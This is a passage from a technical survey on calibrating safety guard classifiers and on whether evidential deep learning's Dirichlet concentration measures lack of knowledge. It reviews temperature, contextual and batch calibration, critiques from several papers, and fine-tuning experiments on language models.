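ProbGuard was tested after ten tokens, with three language models and three sets of prompts. Its expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 3.7% over the nine combinations, compared with 13.1% for the streaming version of Qwen3Guard and 31.8% for Llama Guard 3. It also had the lowest mean squared error in all nine. In one combination, a classifier that reads the language model's hidden states had a slightly lower ECE than ProbGuard, 9.4% compared with 9.9%.

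These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones, because ECE here measures agreement with the share of unsafe continuations, not with human labels. The comparison also favors ProbGuard, since Llama Guard 3 was not trained to forecast unfinished responses. Most of the gain probably comes from the training target. With Qwen3-8B and one set of prompts, a version of ProbGuard that used only the generated tokens, not their probabilities, had an ECE of 1.8%, compared with 2.5% for the full version and 9.8% for the streaming Qwen3Guard.

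The 16 continuations give real counts, which could define a Dirichlet distribution. If eight were unsafe, the concentrations would be (9, 9). Their sum, S, would be 18 for every input, familiar or not, so training on this target improves the mean but doesn't help identify unfamiliar inputs.

### Three ways to recalibrate a finished guard

Temperature scaling divides both logits by one number, T, which the operator chooses to minimize log loss on labelled held-out data. An unsafe logit of 12 and a safe logit of 10 give a score of 0.88 at T = 1 and 0.73 at T = 2. A T above 1 moves every score towards 0.5 but never past it, so the verdicts stay the same.

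The other two methods need no labeled examples. Contextual calibration divides each label's probability by the probability the guard gives that label for a blank input, then rescales the results to add to 1. Batch calibration instead divides by the label's average probability over a batch of traffic.

Contextual calibration and batch calibration can both change a guard's verdicts. After contextual calibration, a guard flags every prompt with a higher unsafe score than a blank input. Llama Guard 3 gives the blank input a score of 0.095, so a prompt that scored 0.2 before calibration scores 0.70 after it. WildGuard gives the blank input a score of 0.005, so it flags any prompt that scored above 0.005 before calibration. After batch calibration, a guard flags every prompt whose original unsafe score is above the batch average.

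Liu and colleagues fitted T on XSTest and applied it to all the other datasets. The table gives the average ECE for some of their guards.

| Guard and task | Original | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, prompts | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 24.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 21.3% |
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 21.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, responses | 24.0% | 22.0% | 30.6% | 23.7% |
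| WildGuard, responses | 18.8% | 18.3% | 20.8% | 18.6% |
| MD-Judge, responses | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% | 14.6% |

Contextual calibration lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts for every guard except WildGuard. The low dividing line between safe and unsafe explains WildGuard's results, because it pushes predictions towards "unsafe". WildGuard's ECE fell from 4.4% to 0.2% on a dataset of only unsafe prompts, where flagging everything is correct, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI Moderation, where about two-thirds of the prompts are safe. The push towards "unsafe" also helped on the jailbreak prompts, where contextual calibration cut WildGuard's ECE from 34.9% to 26.2%, while temperature scaling only cut it to 34.3%.

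Batch calibration works poorly when nearly all the traffic has the same label. In a batch of only unsafe prompts, it labels those with below-average scores "safe". On one such dataset, batch calibration raised WildGuard's ECE from 6.3% to 30.6%.

Temperature scaling works much better when the temperature T is fitted on held-out data that resembles the traffic. Fitting T on 100 WildGuardMix examples cut Llama Guard 3's ECE on that dataset's test prompts from 20.5% to 16.4%, while fitting it on XSTest cut ECE only to 20.4%. Hu fitted T on half of the benchmark items and tested it on the other half. Across six general-purpose models, ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, with fitted temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0. Llama-3.1-8B's ECE fell from 36.8% to 11.8%, but the model still flagged 85% of harmless content because the scaling did not change its verdicts.

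The same limit applies to detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to make an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that temperature scaling roughly halved the ECE of two detectors but left their false-alarm rates on difficult harmless inputs unchanged, at 38.25% and 47.02%. In *From Detection to Decision* (2026), one detector gave the attacks it missed an average attack probability of only 0.0107. A temperature of 2 would raise such a score to 0.09, and a temperature of 9 would raise it to 0.38, which is still below the usual threshold of 0.5.

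### A wrong mean and an undetermined S

All these methods correct the mean of the distribution. ECE depends only on the mean, so it can't be used to check whether S is right. If a guard returns (1, 1) for a thousand prompts, half of which are unsafe, its ECE is zero. If it returned (50, 50) instead, its ECE would still be zero, but vacuity would fall from 1 to 0.02.

Fitting T does not help either, because adding a constant to both logits does not change the log loss. Any test of S therefore needs to measure something other than the calibration of the mean.

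Limiting the size of the logits caps S but does not determine it. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) presents a guard for text and images whose two logits are cosine similarities divided by 0.2. Each logit therefore lies between −5 and 5, so S cannot exceed 297 under the exponential conversion. Within that range, logits of (4, 4) and (−4, −4) both give a score of 0.5, but S is 109 for the first pair and 0.04 for the second.

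### How temperature changes the order of S

Temperature scaling doesn't determine S, but it does change it. Under the exponential conversion, it can even reverse the order of two inputs:

| Logits | Highest probability, T = 1 | S, T = 1 | Highest probability, T = 2 | S, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5.1, 4.9) | 0.55 | 298 | 0.52 | 24.4 |
| (5.9, −10) | above 0.9999 | 365 | 0.9996 | 19.1 |

At T = 1, a detector that flags low S would rank the input with logits (5.1, 4.9) as less familiar than the other input, but at T = 2 it would do the opposite. The order reverses at a T of about 1.3, which is lower than any temperature Hu fitted.

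This happens because S is a sum of exponentials. At a low T, the largest logit dominates the sum, so (5.9, −10) has the larger S. As T rises, the average logit matters more, and (5.1, 4.9) has the higher average, at 5.0 compared with −2.05.

Adding 1 to each concentration, so that α_k = exp(z_k) + 1, does not prevent the reversal. The software library *probly* (2026) uses this formula for evidential deep learning. With it, the S values for the two inputs are 300 and 367 at T = 1, and 26.4 and 21.1 at T = 2.

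Mutual information keeps the same order for these two inputs, but not for every pair. For logits of (5.1, 4.9) and (5.75, 3), mutual information is 0.0017 and 0.0015 at T = 1, but 0.020 and 0.022 at T = 2. The ReLU conversion keeps the order of S, because T divides all the evidence by the same number, but the conversion changes the guard's probabilities.

With two classes, temperature scaling never changes how inputs rank by highest probability. That probability depends only on the size of the difference between the two logits, and scaling divides every difference by the same temperature T. A detector based on the highest probability therefore has the same AUROC before and after scaling. With three labels, as in Qwen3Guard, the ranking can change. For example, logits of (3, 0, 0) and (2, 0, −18) give highest probabilities of 0.91 and 0.88 at T = 1, but 0.69 and 0.73 at T = 2.

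Contextual calibration also changes S if the operator applies it to the concentrations. For WildGuard, it would multiply the unsafe concentration by 200 and leave the safe one almost unchanged. An output with concentrations of 1 for unsafe and 99 for safe would become 200 and 99.5, which triples S and changes the verdict to "unsafe".

An operator should therefore set the temperature, and finish any other recalibration, before choosing a threshold on S. A rule that flags inputs with S below 100 would accept both inputs in the table at T = 1 and flag both at T = 2. Moving the threshold cannot fully correct for a new T, because the inputs' order by S may also have changed.

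If the operator expects to refit T as traffic changes, computing S from the original logits and using T only for the probabilities is simpler. Setting α_k to S times the recalibrated probability of class k combines the two in one Dirichlet distribution. For logits of (5.1, 4.9) and a T of 2, the concentrations are about (157, 142). S stays at 298 for any T, so refitting T does not affect the threshold.

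## Whether learned concentration measures lack of knowledge

Unlike cross-entropy, evidential losses depend on the total concentration S, so training pushes S towards a particular value. Several theoretical papers since 2022 argue that this value is a poor measure of how much a classifier has learned. The simplest reason is that the standard losses don't favor a higher S when there is more data. Suppose a developer collects ten times as many labels, and the share of "unsafe" labels for each kind of prompt stays the same. These losses add up one term per label, so the loss of every possible output grows tenfold, and the same output, with the same S, still minimizes it.

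### Learning a distribution from single labels

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) trace the problem to missing data. Labels are random draws from a prompt's class probabilities, so a model can estimate those probabilities from enough labels. Estimating a Dirichlet distribution the same way would require a sample of probability vectors drawn from it. No such sample can exist, because each prompt has one fixed set of class probabilities and the Dirichlet describes a belief about them.

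Many evidential losses avoid this difficulty by averaging an ordinary loss over the predictions that the Dirichlet allows, but this favors false certainty. For example, one guard might put all its weight on p(unsafe) = 0.7 while another splits its weight equally between 0.5 and 0.9, so that both have a mean of 0.7. If the label is "unsafe", the average log loss is 0.36 for the first guard and 0.40 for the second. If the label is "safe", it is 1.20 and 1.50. Spreading the weight gives a higher average loss either way, and the same holds for any convex loss, including squared error. The loss is therefore lowest when the guard puts all its weight on a single prediction, even after only ten labels.

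Developers counter this with a penalty, weighted by λ, for moving away from the flat distribution. Bengs and colleagues object that λ then determines how certain the guard appears. They add that an output can be flat for reasons other than ignorance. If reviewers split evenly on a prompt, concentrating the distribution near 0.5 lowers the loss only slightly, so even a small penalty can outweigh the gain. This is why a guard trained with Sensoy and colleagues' loss can assign concentrations of about (1.12, 1.12) to a painkiller question that its training data cover well.

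The 2022 paper sets two requirements for a suitable loss. First, the expected uncertainty should fall as labels accumulate, without ever rising. Second, with unlimited labels, the distribution should converge on the true probability. According to the paper's three theorems, the averaged loss fails without a penalty, a large λ violates the second requirement, and a small λ violates the first.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found an error in the proofs for large and small λ. Both proofs take the differential entropy of a single point to be 0, but it is minus infinity. A penalty based on entropy is therefore infinite for a single point at any positive λ. The theorem about small λ fails, since it relied on the single point being the best output. The conclusion about large λ still holds in a stronger form,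 because Shen and colleagues show that the second requirement fails at every positive λ.

The simulation in the 2022 paper seems to contradict the argument about the amount of data. With λ at 1 and labels split evenly, the entropy of the best distribution fell from 9.6 bits for 10 labels to 3.2 bits for 100,000. But the entropy depends almost entirely on λ divided by the number of labels. For example, it was 6.53 bits both for a λ of 0.1 with 100 labels and for a λ of 10 with 10,000 labels. This would happen if the simulation counted the penalty once for the whole dataset instead of once per label. The method would then resemble ordinary Bayesian updating, in which the prior matters less as data accumulate.

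This suggests shrinking λ as the dataset grows. Bengs and colleagues mention this remedy but object that the developer would still be setting the uncertainty. The same λ would also apply to English prompts with thousands of similar training examples and to Amharic prompts with none.

### Two beliefs with the same expected loss

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) argue that no loss that compares a second-order prediction with one label is likely to reward honest uncertainty. Losses that do reward it exist for ordinary probabilities. A loss is a proper scoring rule if a forecaster can never do better, on average, than by reporting their true belief, and it is strictly proper if every other report does worse on average. Log loss and squared error are both strictly proper.

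A guard with the Dirichlet belief (1, 1) and a guard with the belief (50, 50) both assign probability 0.5 to the next label being "unsafe". For any report, the expected loss under either belief is the average of the losses for an "unsafe" label and a "safe" one. The same reports are therefore best for both guards, so no loss can strictly favor reporting (1, 1) for the first guard and (50, 50) for the second.

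The formal theorem of Bengs and colleagues is broader. It rules out even non-strict proper rules under either of two conditions, which they acknowledge do not cover every loss. One condition is that the loss falls exactly when the mean probability of the observed label rises. As stated, the theorem rules out too much under this condition, because with two classes the squared error of the mean prediction meets it, and an honest report always minimizes that error. The squared error still can't be used to learn S, because every other report with the same mean does equally well.

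Shen and colleagues reply that the theorem has limited scope because evidential methods minimize a KL divergence from a target distribution. That reply works if the target contains information beyond the label, such as the predictions of many separately trained models. It doesn't work for a Prior Network or Posterior Network on familiar data, where a single label determines the whole target.

### A fixed target for familiar inputs

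Shen and colleagues also show that three standard losses are equivalent on familiar data: the reverse-KL loss of Prior Networks, the loss of Posterior Networks, and the loss of a related method called belief matching. All three share the Prior Network target of 1 + ν for the labelled class and 1 for every other class. Here ν is the hand-chosen β in a Prior Network and 1/λ in the other two losses.

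The density of this target is proportional to p_k^ν, where k is the labelled class. The reverse KL divergence averages logarithms of densities, so when the labels for an input vary, the targets combine into

ν × Σ η_k ln p_k

where η_k is the true share of labels for class k. This is the logarithm of another Dirichlet density, up to a constant. Its concentrations, which are the best possible output for the input, are

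α_k = 1 + ν η_k

The shares η_k add up to 1, so S = K + ν for every familiar input. The table shows the result for a two-class guard, with the unsafe class first.

| True label shares | Best output, λ = 0.1 | Best output, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (10, 2) | (91, 11) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (6, 6) | (51, 51) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 11) | (1, 101) |

S is 12 (vacuity 0.17) throughout the λ = 0.1 column and 102 (vacuity 0.02) throughout the λ = 0.01 column, whatever the amount of data. Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026) derived the same constant vacuity in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* by treating evidential training as approximate Bayesian inference.

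The formula also shows that uncertainty can rise with more data. If a prompt has one label, "unsafe", the best output at λ = 0.1 is (11, 1). With 10,000 labels that split evenly, it is (6, 6). S is 12 in both cases, but the variance is more than three times as high with 10,000 labels. So the first requirement of Bengs and colleagues can also fail, even though their proof for small λ was wrong.

A constant S on familiar inputs partly helps an operator who only wants to detect unfamiliar ones. The painkiller question has the same target S as a clearly safe question, so a perfectly trained guard would not flag it for being borderline. But S also cannot distinguish between familiar topics. A drug that appears in 5 training prompts has the same target S as one that appears in 5,000, although the guard's verdicts on the rarer drug are probably much less reliable.

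λ also affects the other outputs. For label shares of (0.9, 0.1), the mean p(unsafe) is 0.83 at λ = 0.1 and 0.89 at λ = 0.01. The average entropy, the usual measure of aleatoric uncertainty, is 0.41 nats at λ = 0.1 and 0.34 nats at λ = 0.01, while the true value is 0.33 nats. Aleatoric uncertainty should depend only on the prompt and the policy, but here the measured value depends partly on λ, a training setting.

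The loss of Sensoy and colleagues fits this account only loosely. It uses squared error, for which the best distribution has no simple formula. Shen and colleagues also analyze a modified version whose penalty, unlike the original's, covers all the evidence, so the numbers in the table do not apply to the original loss. The argument about the amount of data still applies, because the original loss also adds up one term per label.

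All of this describes the best possible output, which a real network may not reach, so Shen and colleagues trained networks on samples of different sizes, from a standard image set and from artificial two-dimensional data. They then measured mutual information on held-out familiar inputs. Accuracy rose with more data, but average mutual information stayed almost constant and did not approach zero. When they varied λ instead, the measured aleatoric uncertainty also changed, as the formula predicts.

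### Unfamiliar inputs are left to extrapolation

The formula covers only inputs that occur in the training distribution. A Prior Network also has a target for its OOD training examples, but the other losses have no term for unfamiliar inputs. Two guards could give identical outputs on every English training prompt, and so have the same loss, while one outputs (1, 1) for the Amharic recipe request and the other outputs (1, 101). The architecture, the starting weights and the features the network learns determine which output it gives.

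Experiments show that learned concentration can be an unreliable measure of lack of knowledge. On artificial points from three clusters, belief matching could not distinguish the region with training data from the empty space around it. The same method worked well on photographs, with an AUROC between 0.874 and 0.988 on four out-of-distribution (OOD) sets when CIFAR-10 was the familiar data and mutual information was the score. The Natural Posterior Network's AUROC on those sets was between 0.149 and 0.263, which means it usually ranked the OOD images as more familiar than the CIFAR-10 images.

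An explicit OOD term did not guarantee good detection either. The Prior Network reached an AUROC of only 0.726 on house numbers, although Malinin and Gales had reported 0.982 using the same datasets for familiar inputs, OOD training and OOD testing. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to batch normalization, a common layer that rescales features using averages over a batch of examples, and detection improved when they removed those layers. Language models generally use other forms of normalization, so this problem may not carry over, but a method this sensitive to a routine design choice needs testing on each new architecture.

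Shen and colleagues conclude that evidential methods are better understood as OOD detectors than as measures of uncertainty. They point to the fine-tuned version of the energy score, which pushes −log S below one limit for familiar inputs and above another for OOD inputs. Setting these limits to −log ν and −log K gives nearly the same training targets as a Prior Network. With two classes and λ = 0.01, the limits are −4.6 and −0.7.

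If that view is right, the details of the Dirichlet loss should matter little. Shen and colleagues tested this by replacing the KL divergence with the squared difference between the logarithms of the output and target concentrations, and detection worked about as well as before. They also varied λ from 0.1 down to 0.0001 on CIFAR-10, and average AUROC was best at small values. A small λ sets a very high target S for familiar inputs (10,010 for ten classes at λ = 0.0001), which presumably separates them more widely from inputs that do not produce the learned patterns. A developer who picks λ this way is tuning a detector, and the resulting S cannot be interpreted as a count of examples.

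### A reference from retrained classifiers

Saying that S is wrong requires some idea of what would be right. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose a reference that a researcher can compute in a simulation:

1. Draw many training sets of the same size from the same source.
2. Train an ordinary classifier on each one.
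3. For a given input, collect the classifiers' predictions. Their distribution is the reference.

If the predictions for a prompt range from 0.2 to 0.9 depending on which examples were in the training set, the data do not determine the answer, whereas if they all lie near 0.5, the prompt is borderline. The reference depends on the network, the loss and the optimizer, so Jürgens and colleagues do not call it the true epistemic uncertainty. They argue only that an evidential version of the same network should come close to it.

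They tested this on artificial data with two classes and a single input feature. The training data covered only half of the feature's range, where the true probability of one class varied between 0.5 and 0.9. For the reference, they trained 100 ordinary networks with 100, 500 or 1,000 examples each. An evidential network with no penalty gave intervals that were far too narrow. An entropy penalty at λ = 0.01 widened the intervals, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no data. Varying λ from 0 to 0.5 did not noticeably change the pattern.

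Jürgens and colleagues explain the penalty as an "uncertainty budget". Minimizing the loss at a given λ is equivalent to fixing the total uncertainty over all the training points and letting the network divide it up. Their theorem is fairly weak, as it shows only that some λ and some input give a mismatch. The formula from Shen and colleagues makes the mismatch concrete. Take a kind of prompt that reviewers label unsafe half the time, and suppose each retrained guard simply learns the share of "unsafe" labels in its training set. At λ = 0.01, the evidential guard's standard deviation is always 0.049:

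| Labels for this kind of prompt | Standard deviation of the reference | Evidential guard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.049 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.049 |

The λ setting is right only for about 100 labels, and no single value can suit both a rare drug and a common one.

Jürgens and colleagues also offer the main defense of evidential methods. OOD detection needs only a relative ranking, so S can be useful even if its absolute value means nothing. An arbitrary λ is then acceptable, provided the developer chooses a threshold for each trained guard separately. The constant S on familiar inputs is also harmless for detection. But the objection about extrapolation remains, since the losses do not ensure that unfamiliar inputs rank lower. Only a test on realistic unfamiliar inputs can establish that. An operator also can't use a ranking to determine how many Amharic labels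 a guard still needs, or whether an S of 50 in one guard represents more knowledge than an S of 20 in another.

### Distilling many classifiers into one

Another reply is to give the network a meaningful target. Ensemble distillation trains many ordinary classifiers from different random starting weights, then trains one Dirichlet network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. Shen and colleagues propose a version based on the bootstrap, a statistical method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data:

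1. Draw 100 random subsets of the training data, each with 80% of the examples.
2. Train an ordinary classifier on each subset with cross-entropy.
3. For each training input, collect the 100 predictions.
4. Train one network to output the Dirichlet distribution that makes those predictions most likely.

If the predictions for a prompt have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the Dirichlet with the same mean and variance has a concentration S of 99. With a standard deviation of 0.29, S is about 2. Each target now consists of probabilities instead of a single label, the kind of data Bengs and colleagues said was missing, so the earlier impossibility argument does not apply.

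In the experiments, mutual information from bootstrap distillation fell steadily towards zero as the training set grew, while it stayed nearly constant for the standard methods. This answers the objection about the amount of data. The absolute values still differ slightly from those of the reference, because 80% subsets of one dataset overlap heavily. For a simple average of the labels, the spread between such subsets is half the spread between fresh datasets.

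The gain in detection was small on CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROC with mutual information as the score.

| Method | House numbers | Clothing | TinyImageNet | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief matching | 0.975 | 0.936 | 0.874 | 0.988 |
| Ensemble distillation | 0.958 | 0.927 | 0.890 | 0.957 |
| Bootstrap distillation | 0.972 | 0.944 | 0.896 | 0.982 |

With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, distillation helped more. The average over the four OOD sets was 0.757 for ensemble distillation and 0.706 for belief matching. A developer could therefore get more faithful uncertainty without much better detection.

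Distillation also assumes, as Shen and colleagues state, that the classifiers agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. This assumption can fail. Another variant, which distills predictions from a single network with random parts switched off, had an AUROC of 0.316 on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, worse than guessing. Guards seem especially exposed. A hundred guards fine-tuned from the same language model on overlapping English data might all label an Amharic request "safe" because none of them detects signs of harm. Even a network that reproduced this narrow spread perfectly would output a high S.

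At run time, the method needs only one pass through one network, but training that network requires training all the bootstrap classifiers first. Detection improved as the number of bootstrap classifiers rose from 5 to 100, particularly on CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter guard 100 times may take too much compute. Training 100 small output layers on one frozen guard would take little, but the layers would share the guard's features, so their disagreement could not reveal a difference between inputs that those features leave out.

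### Evidence that grows with nearby data

Carlotti and colleagues replace the fixed ν with an estimate of how many training examples lie near the input:

α_k = 1 + n × d(x) × p_k(x)

Here n is the size of the training set, d(x) is the estimated density of training inputs at x, and p_k(x) is the probability of class k from an ordinary classifier. This resembles a Posterior Network, which also multiplies counts by densities, but the developer trains the density and the classifier separately, with one density for all classes and no evidential loss. An unmodified existing guard could supply the probabilities.

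This answers two of the objections. At a fixed density, evidence grows in proportion to n, and it falls where training examples are rare. Carlotti and colleagues prove that the distribution converges to the true class probabilities as data accumulate, if both the density estimate and the classifier become accurate. This condition is demanding for text, because the number of possible inputs is enormous and density estimates can be poor.

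In distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from other images, the method had an AUROC of 0.900 against CIFAR-100 and 0.966 against house numbers. An ensemble that needs several passes per image had 0.907 and 0.963. On a harder task, spotting stars among the spectra of galaxies and quasars, the method scored 0.679 and the ensemble 0.743. The method beat the evidential methods in these tests, but some of those were much less accurate classifiers. The Posterior Network classified 82% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and the new method 95%, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how each method treats uncertainty.

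Removing parts of the method gives the most informative result. The last column shows the Brier score, which is the squared error of the mean prediction on familiar images (lower is better).

| Version (CIFAR-10) | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, house numbers | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.900 | 0.969 | 95.0% | 0.098 |
| Without the density | 0.504 | 0.501 | 95.0% | 0.083 |
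| Without n | 0.900 | 0.969 | 95.0% | 0.765 |
| Without the classifier | 0.900 | 0.969 | 10.0% | 0.900 |

Detection is no better than guessing without the density, but removing the classifier doesn't change it. If vacuity is the score, this follows from the formula S = K + n × d(x), because ranking inputs by S is the same as ranking them by density. The Dirichlet distribution is a convenient way to pull the class probabilities towards an even split, but it doesn't improve detection.

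The method removes the dependence on λ but, like a Posterior Network, makes S depend on the scale of the features. It uses 640 features for CIFAR-10, and doubling every feature's value would divide the evidence by 2^640. Feature collapse also remains a risk. Shen and colleagues saw it in a Posterior Network with two features, where the density was correctly low in empty regions but the network had placed the OOD images among the familiar ones.

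### A more flexible distribution

Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, blame a different part of the method, the Dirichlet distribution itself. They trained a standard evidential network on clean and ambiguous handwritten digits, with images of clothing as the OOD inputs. Its uncertainty for the ambiguous digits overlapped heavily with its uncertainty for the clothing. Their remedy is the flexible Dirichlet distribution, which mixes K ordinary ones:

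Σ w_k × Dirichlet(α + τ e_k)

The weights w_k add up to 1, and τ e_k adds τ to the concentration of class k alone. The network outputs α, τ and the weights for each input. With α = (1, 1), τ = 98 and equal weights, a guard's output is an even mixture of (99, 1) and (1, 99). This mixture has nearly all its probability close to 0 and 1, like the corner state (0.01, 0.01), but without concentrations below 1. On the digits, the new method's uncertainty rose from clean to ambiguous to clothing images, as intended.

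Yoon and Kim also report that its epistemic uncertainty falls with more training data, but the loss does not explain this. The loss is the expected squared error of the predictions plus the squared error of the weights, so each label again contributes one term. For any familiar input, the loss is lowest when the mean and the weights both equal the true label shares and the variance is zero. This is the single point that Bengs and colleagues warned about, and it is the same target for 10 labels as for 10,000. The fall in uncertainty must therefore come from how the network trains and generalizes. One possible cause is the limit that Yoon and Kim place on how sharply the network's outputs can change between similar inputs, which also restrains α.

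The method therefore addresses the criticism that a Dirichlet is too rigid, and it removes λ. But the loss still does not reward accurate uncertainty, which is the more fundamental objection. A developer who adopts the method for its measured behavior would need to check that this behavior holds when the architecture or dataset changes.

### Testing whether S deserves its interpretation

AUROC measures only how well S ranks inputs, so it cannot show whether S is correct as a quantity. Carlotti and colleagues also test magnitude with the Brier score on OOD inputs, which measures how far the mean prediction is from an even split. Their method scored 0.325 on CIFAR-100 and 0.111 on house numbers, while the ensemble, with similar AUROC, scored 0.522 and 0.420. The ensemble therefore ranked OOD images well but was much more confident about them than their method was.

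A network can pass the test by spreading its probabilities across the classes on every input, familiar or not. The standard evidential network had the best OOD Brier scores, 0.096 and 0.049, but its AUROC was only about 0.75 on both sets and its accuracy on familiar images was 75%. The test also treats an even split as the right answer for every unfamiliar input, so it would penalize a multilingual guard that correctly labels an Amharic recipe request "safe" with 95% confidence. Like ECE, the score depends only on the mean, so it cannot check S.

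A developer can test whether S reflects knowledge by changing the amount of training data, as Shen and colleagues did. For a guard, it is more useful to vary one kind of input at a time. For example, the developer can train copies of the guard that differ only in whether they saw 0, 100 or 1,000 labelled Amharic prompts, then measure S on held-out Amharic prompts. If S reflects knowledge, it should rise with the number of Amharic examples and change little on English prompts. If S stays the same while accuracy on Amharic improves, it is not measuring what the guard has learned.

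A further test needs two independent reviewers for each prompt. One label reveals only the mean of a distribution, but the chance that two labels agree also depends on its variance. For outputs with a mean of 0.5, the expected rate of agreement is 0.5 plus twice the variance:

| Guard's output | Expected agreement between two reviewers |
|---|---|
| (50, 50) | 50.5% |
| (6, 6) | 53.8% |
| (1, 1) | 66.7% |
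| (0.01, 0.01) | 99.0% |

Suppose a guard returns about (1, 1) for 300 Amharic prompts, and two annotators label each one. If they agree on about 200, their labels match that distribution. If they agree on 297, nearly all the prompts have clear answers that the guard fails to predict, and the distribution should put more weight near 0 and 1. If they agree on 150, the prompts are borderline, and the guard's low S wrongly signals a lack of knowledge when the uncertainty is aleatoric.

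The argument of Bengs and colleagues does not apply to this test because their theorem concerns losses computed from one label at a time. The test measures how much the true probabilities vary among prompts that the guard treats alike, which differs slightly from how uncertain anyone should be about one prompt. This variation is still a useful form of ignorance to measure because it shrinks as the guard learns to tell the prompts apart. However, the test requires labels for the unfamiliar prompts, and its result applies only to the kinds of prompt in the sample.

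## Tests on fine-tuned language models

Most experiments so far used small image classifiers, whereas a guard model starts from a large language model. Since 2025, several researchers have fine-tuned language models with evidential losses, mostly on multiple-choice questions. The models' probabilities usually became better calibrated, but the gains in detecting unfamiliar inputs were less reliable, and one set of impressive scores came mostly from miscounting the answer options.

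### How IB-EDL limits evidence

Standard evidential training lets the evidence for the correct class grow without limit. Li, Rügamer and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning*, restrain it with a method called IB-EDL. IB stands for information bottleneck, the principle that a network's internal representation should keep whatever predicts the label and discard the rest of the input. The method has four steps:

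1. For each answer option, the model outputs the mean μ_k and spread σ_k of a bell-shaped distribution over the logit, instead of one logit.
2. Training draws several sets of logits from these distributions (20, for example) and converts each set with α_k = 1 + softplus(z_k).
3. The loss is the squared-error loss of Sensoy and colleagues, averaged over the draws, plus β times the penalty ½ Σ (μ_k² + σ_k² − 2 ln σ_k). This replaces the usual penalty on evidence for wrong classes.
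4. In use, the model averages the drawn logits and converts the average into one Dirichlet distribution.

Apart from a constant, the penalty is the KL divergence from a normal distribution with mean 0 and spread 1. The table shows its effect on a two-class guard when the spread is 1, with the constant set so that the lowest penalty is 0.

| Mean logits (unsafe, safe) | Concentrations | K/S | Penalty |
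|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1.69, 1.69) | 0.59 | 0 |
| (3, −3) | (4.05, 1.05) | 0.39 | 9 |
| (10, −3) | (11.0, 1.05) | 0.17 | 54.5 |
| (−5, −5) | (1.01, 1.01) | 0.99 | 25 |

For a prompt labelled "unsafe", moving from the second row to the third lowers the squared-error loss by only about 0.11 but raises the penalty by 45.5. The extra evidence therefore reduces the total loss only if β is below about 0.0024, so the total loss is now lowest at a finite amount of evidence. But the last row shows that the penalty also discourages the flat distribution, pulling every training input towards a middling vacuity of 0.59 rather than towards ignorance. The loss still adds one term per label and has no term for unfamiliar inputs, so the theoretical objections to evidential losses apply here too.

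For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the method increases the parameter count and the computation by only about 2% each, even if the output covers the whole vocabulary.

### Better calibration, except with noisy labels

Li and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on six multiple-choice datasets using LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They computed the evidence from the next-token logits for the letters A to D, much as a guard model's score is computed from the logits for "safe" and "unsafe". The table shows their results averaged over the six datasets. Laplace-LoRA, one of the methods compared, estimates a distribution over the fine-tuned weights and averages predictions over it.

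| Method | ECE, Llama 2 7B | ECE, Llama 3 8B | Accuracy, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.2% | 11.4% | 87.3% |
| Ensemble | 15.0% | 10.3% | 87.2% |
| Laplace-LoRA | 13.6% | 6.6% | 86.8% |
| Standard evidential loss | 11.4% | 7.6% | 86.8% |
| Relaxed-EDL | 7.3% | 5.0% | 87.1% |
| IB-EDL | 4.8% | 3.4% | 87.7% |

IB-EDL cut the average calibration error by about 70% without losing accuracy. The comparison doesn't include temperature scaling, which needs much less computation and which a developer of a safety classifier would try first.

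The standard evidential loss did not always improve calibration. On SciQ, a set of science questions, it raised Llama 3's ECE from 5.7% to 11.1%. Only 6.9% of the answers were wrong, so at least 4 points of the 11.1% must have come from correct answers with too little confidence.

Noisy labels made calibration much worse. Li and colleagues randomly changed the labels of 30% of the training questions and tested on clean ones. Evidential training helped preserve accuracy. On OpenBookQA, Llama 3 scored 78.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, 85.6% with the standard evidential loss and 86.1% with IB-EDL. But the standard loss and IB-EDL each had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than ordinary fine-tuning on five of the six datasets. On SciQ, the ECE was 16.3% for ordinary fine-tuning, 25.0% for IB-EDL and 48.4% for the standard loss.

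Some underconfidence is natural here, because a model that learned the noisy label frequencies would give the right answer a probability of roughly 0.7 but get more than 90% of the clean questions right. The standard loss made the model much more underconfident than that, since an ECE of 48.4% with 92.9% accuracy implies an average confidence below 59%. This fits the earlier calculation for the painkiller question, where conflicting labels drove the evidence almost to zero. Safety labels often conflict, so a guard developer should expect some of the same underconfidence.

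### A fifth answer option

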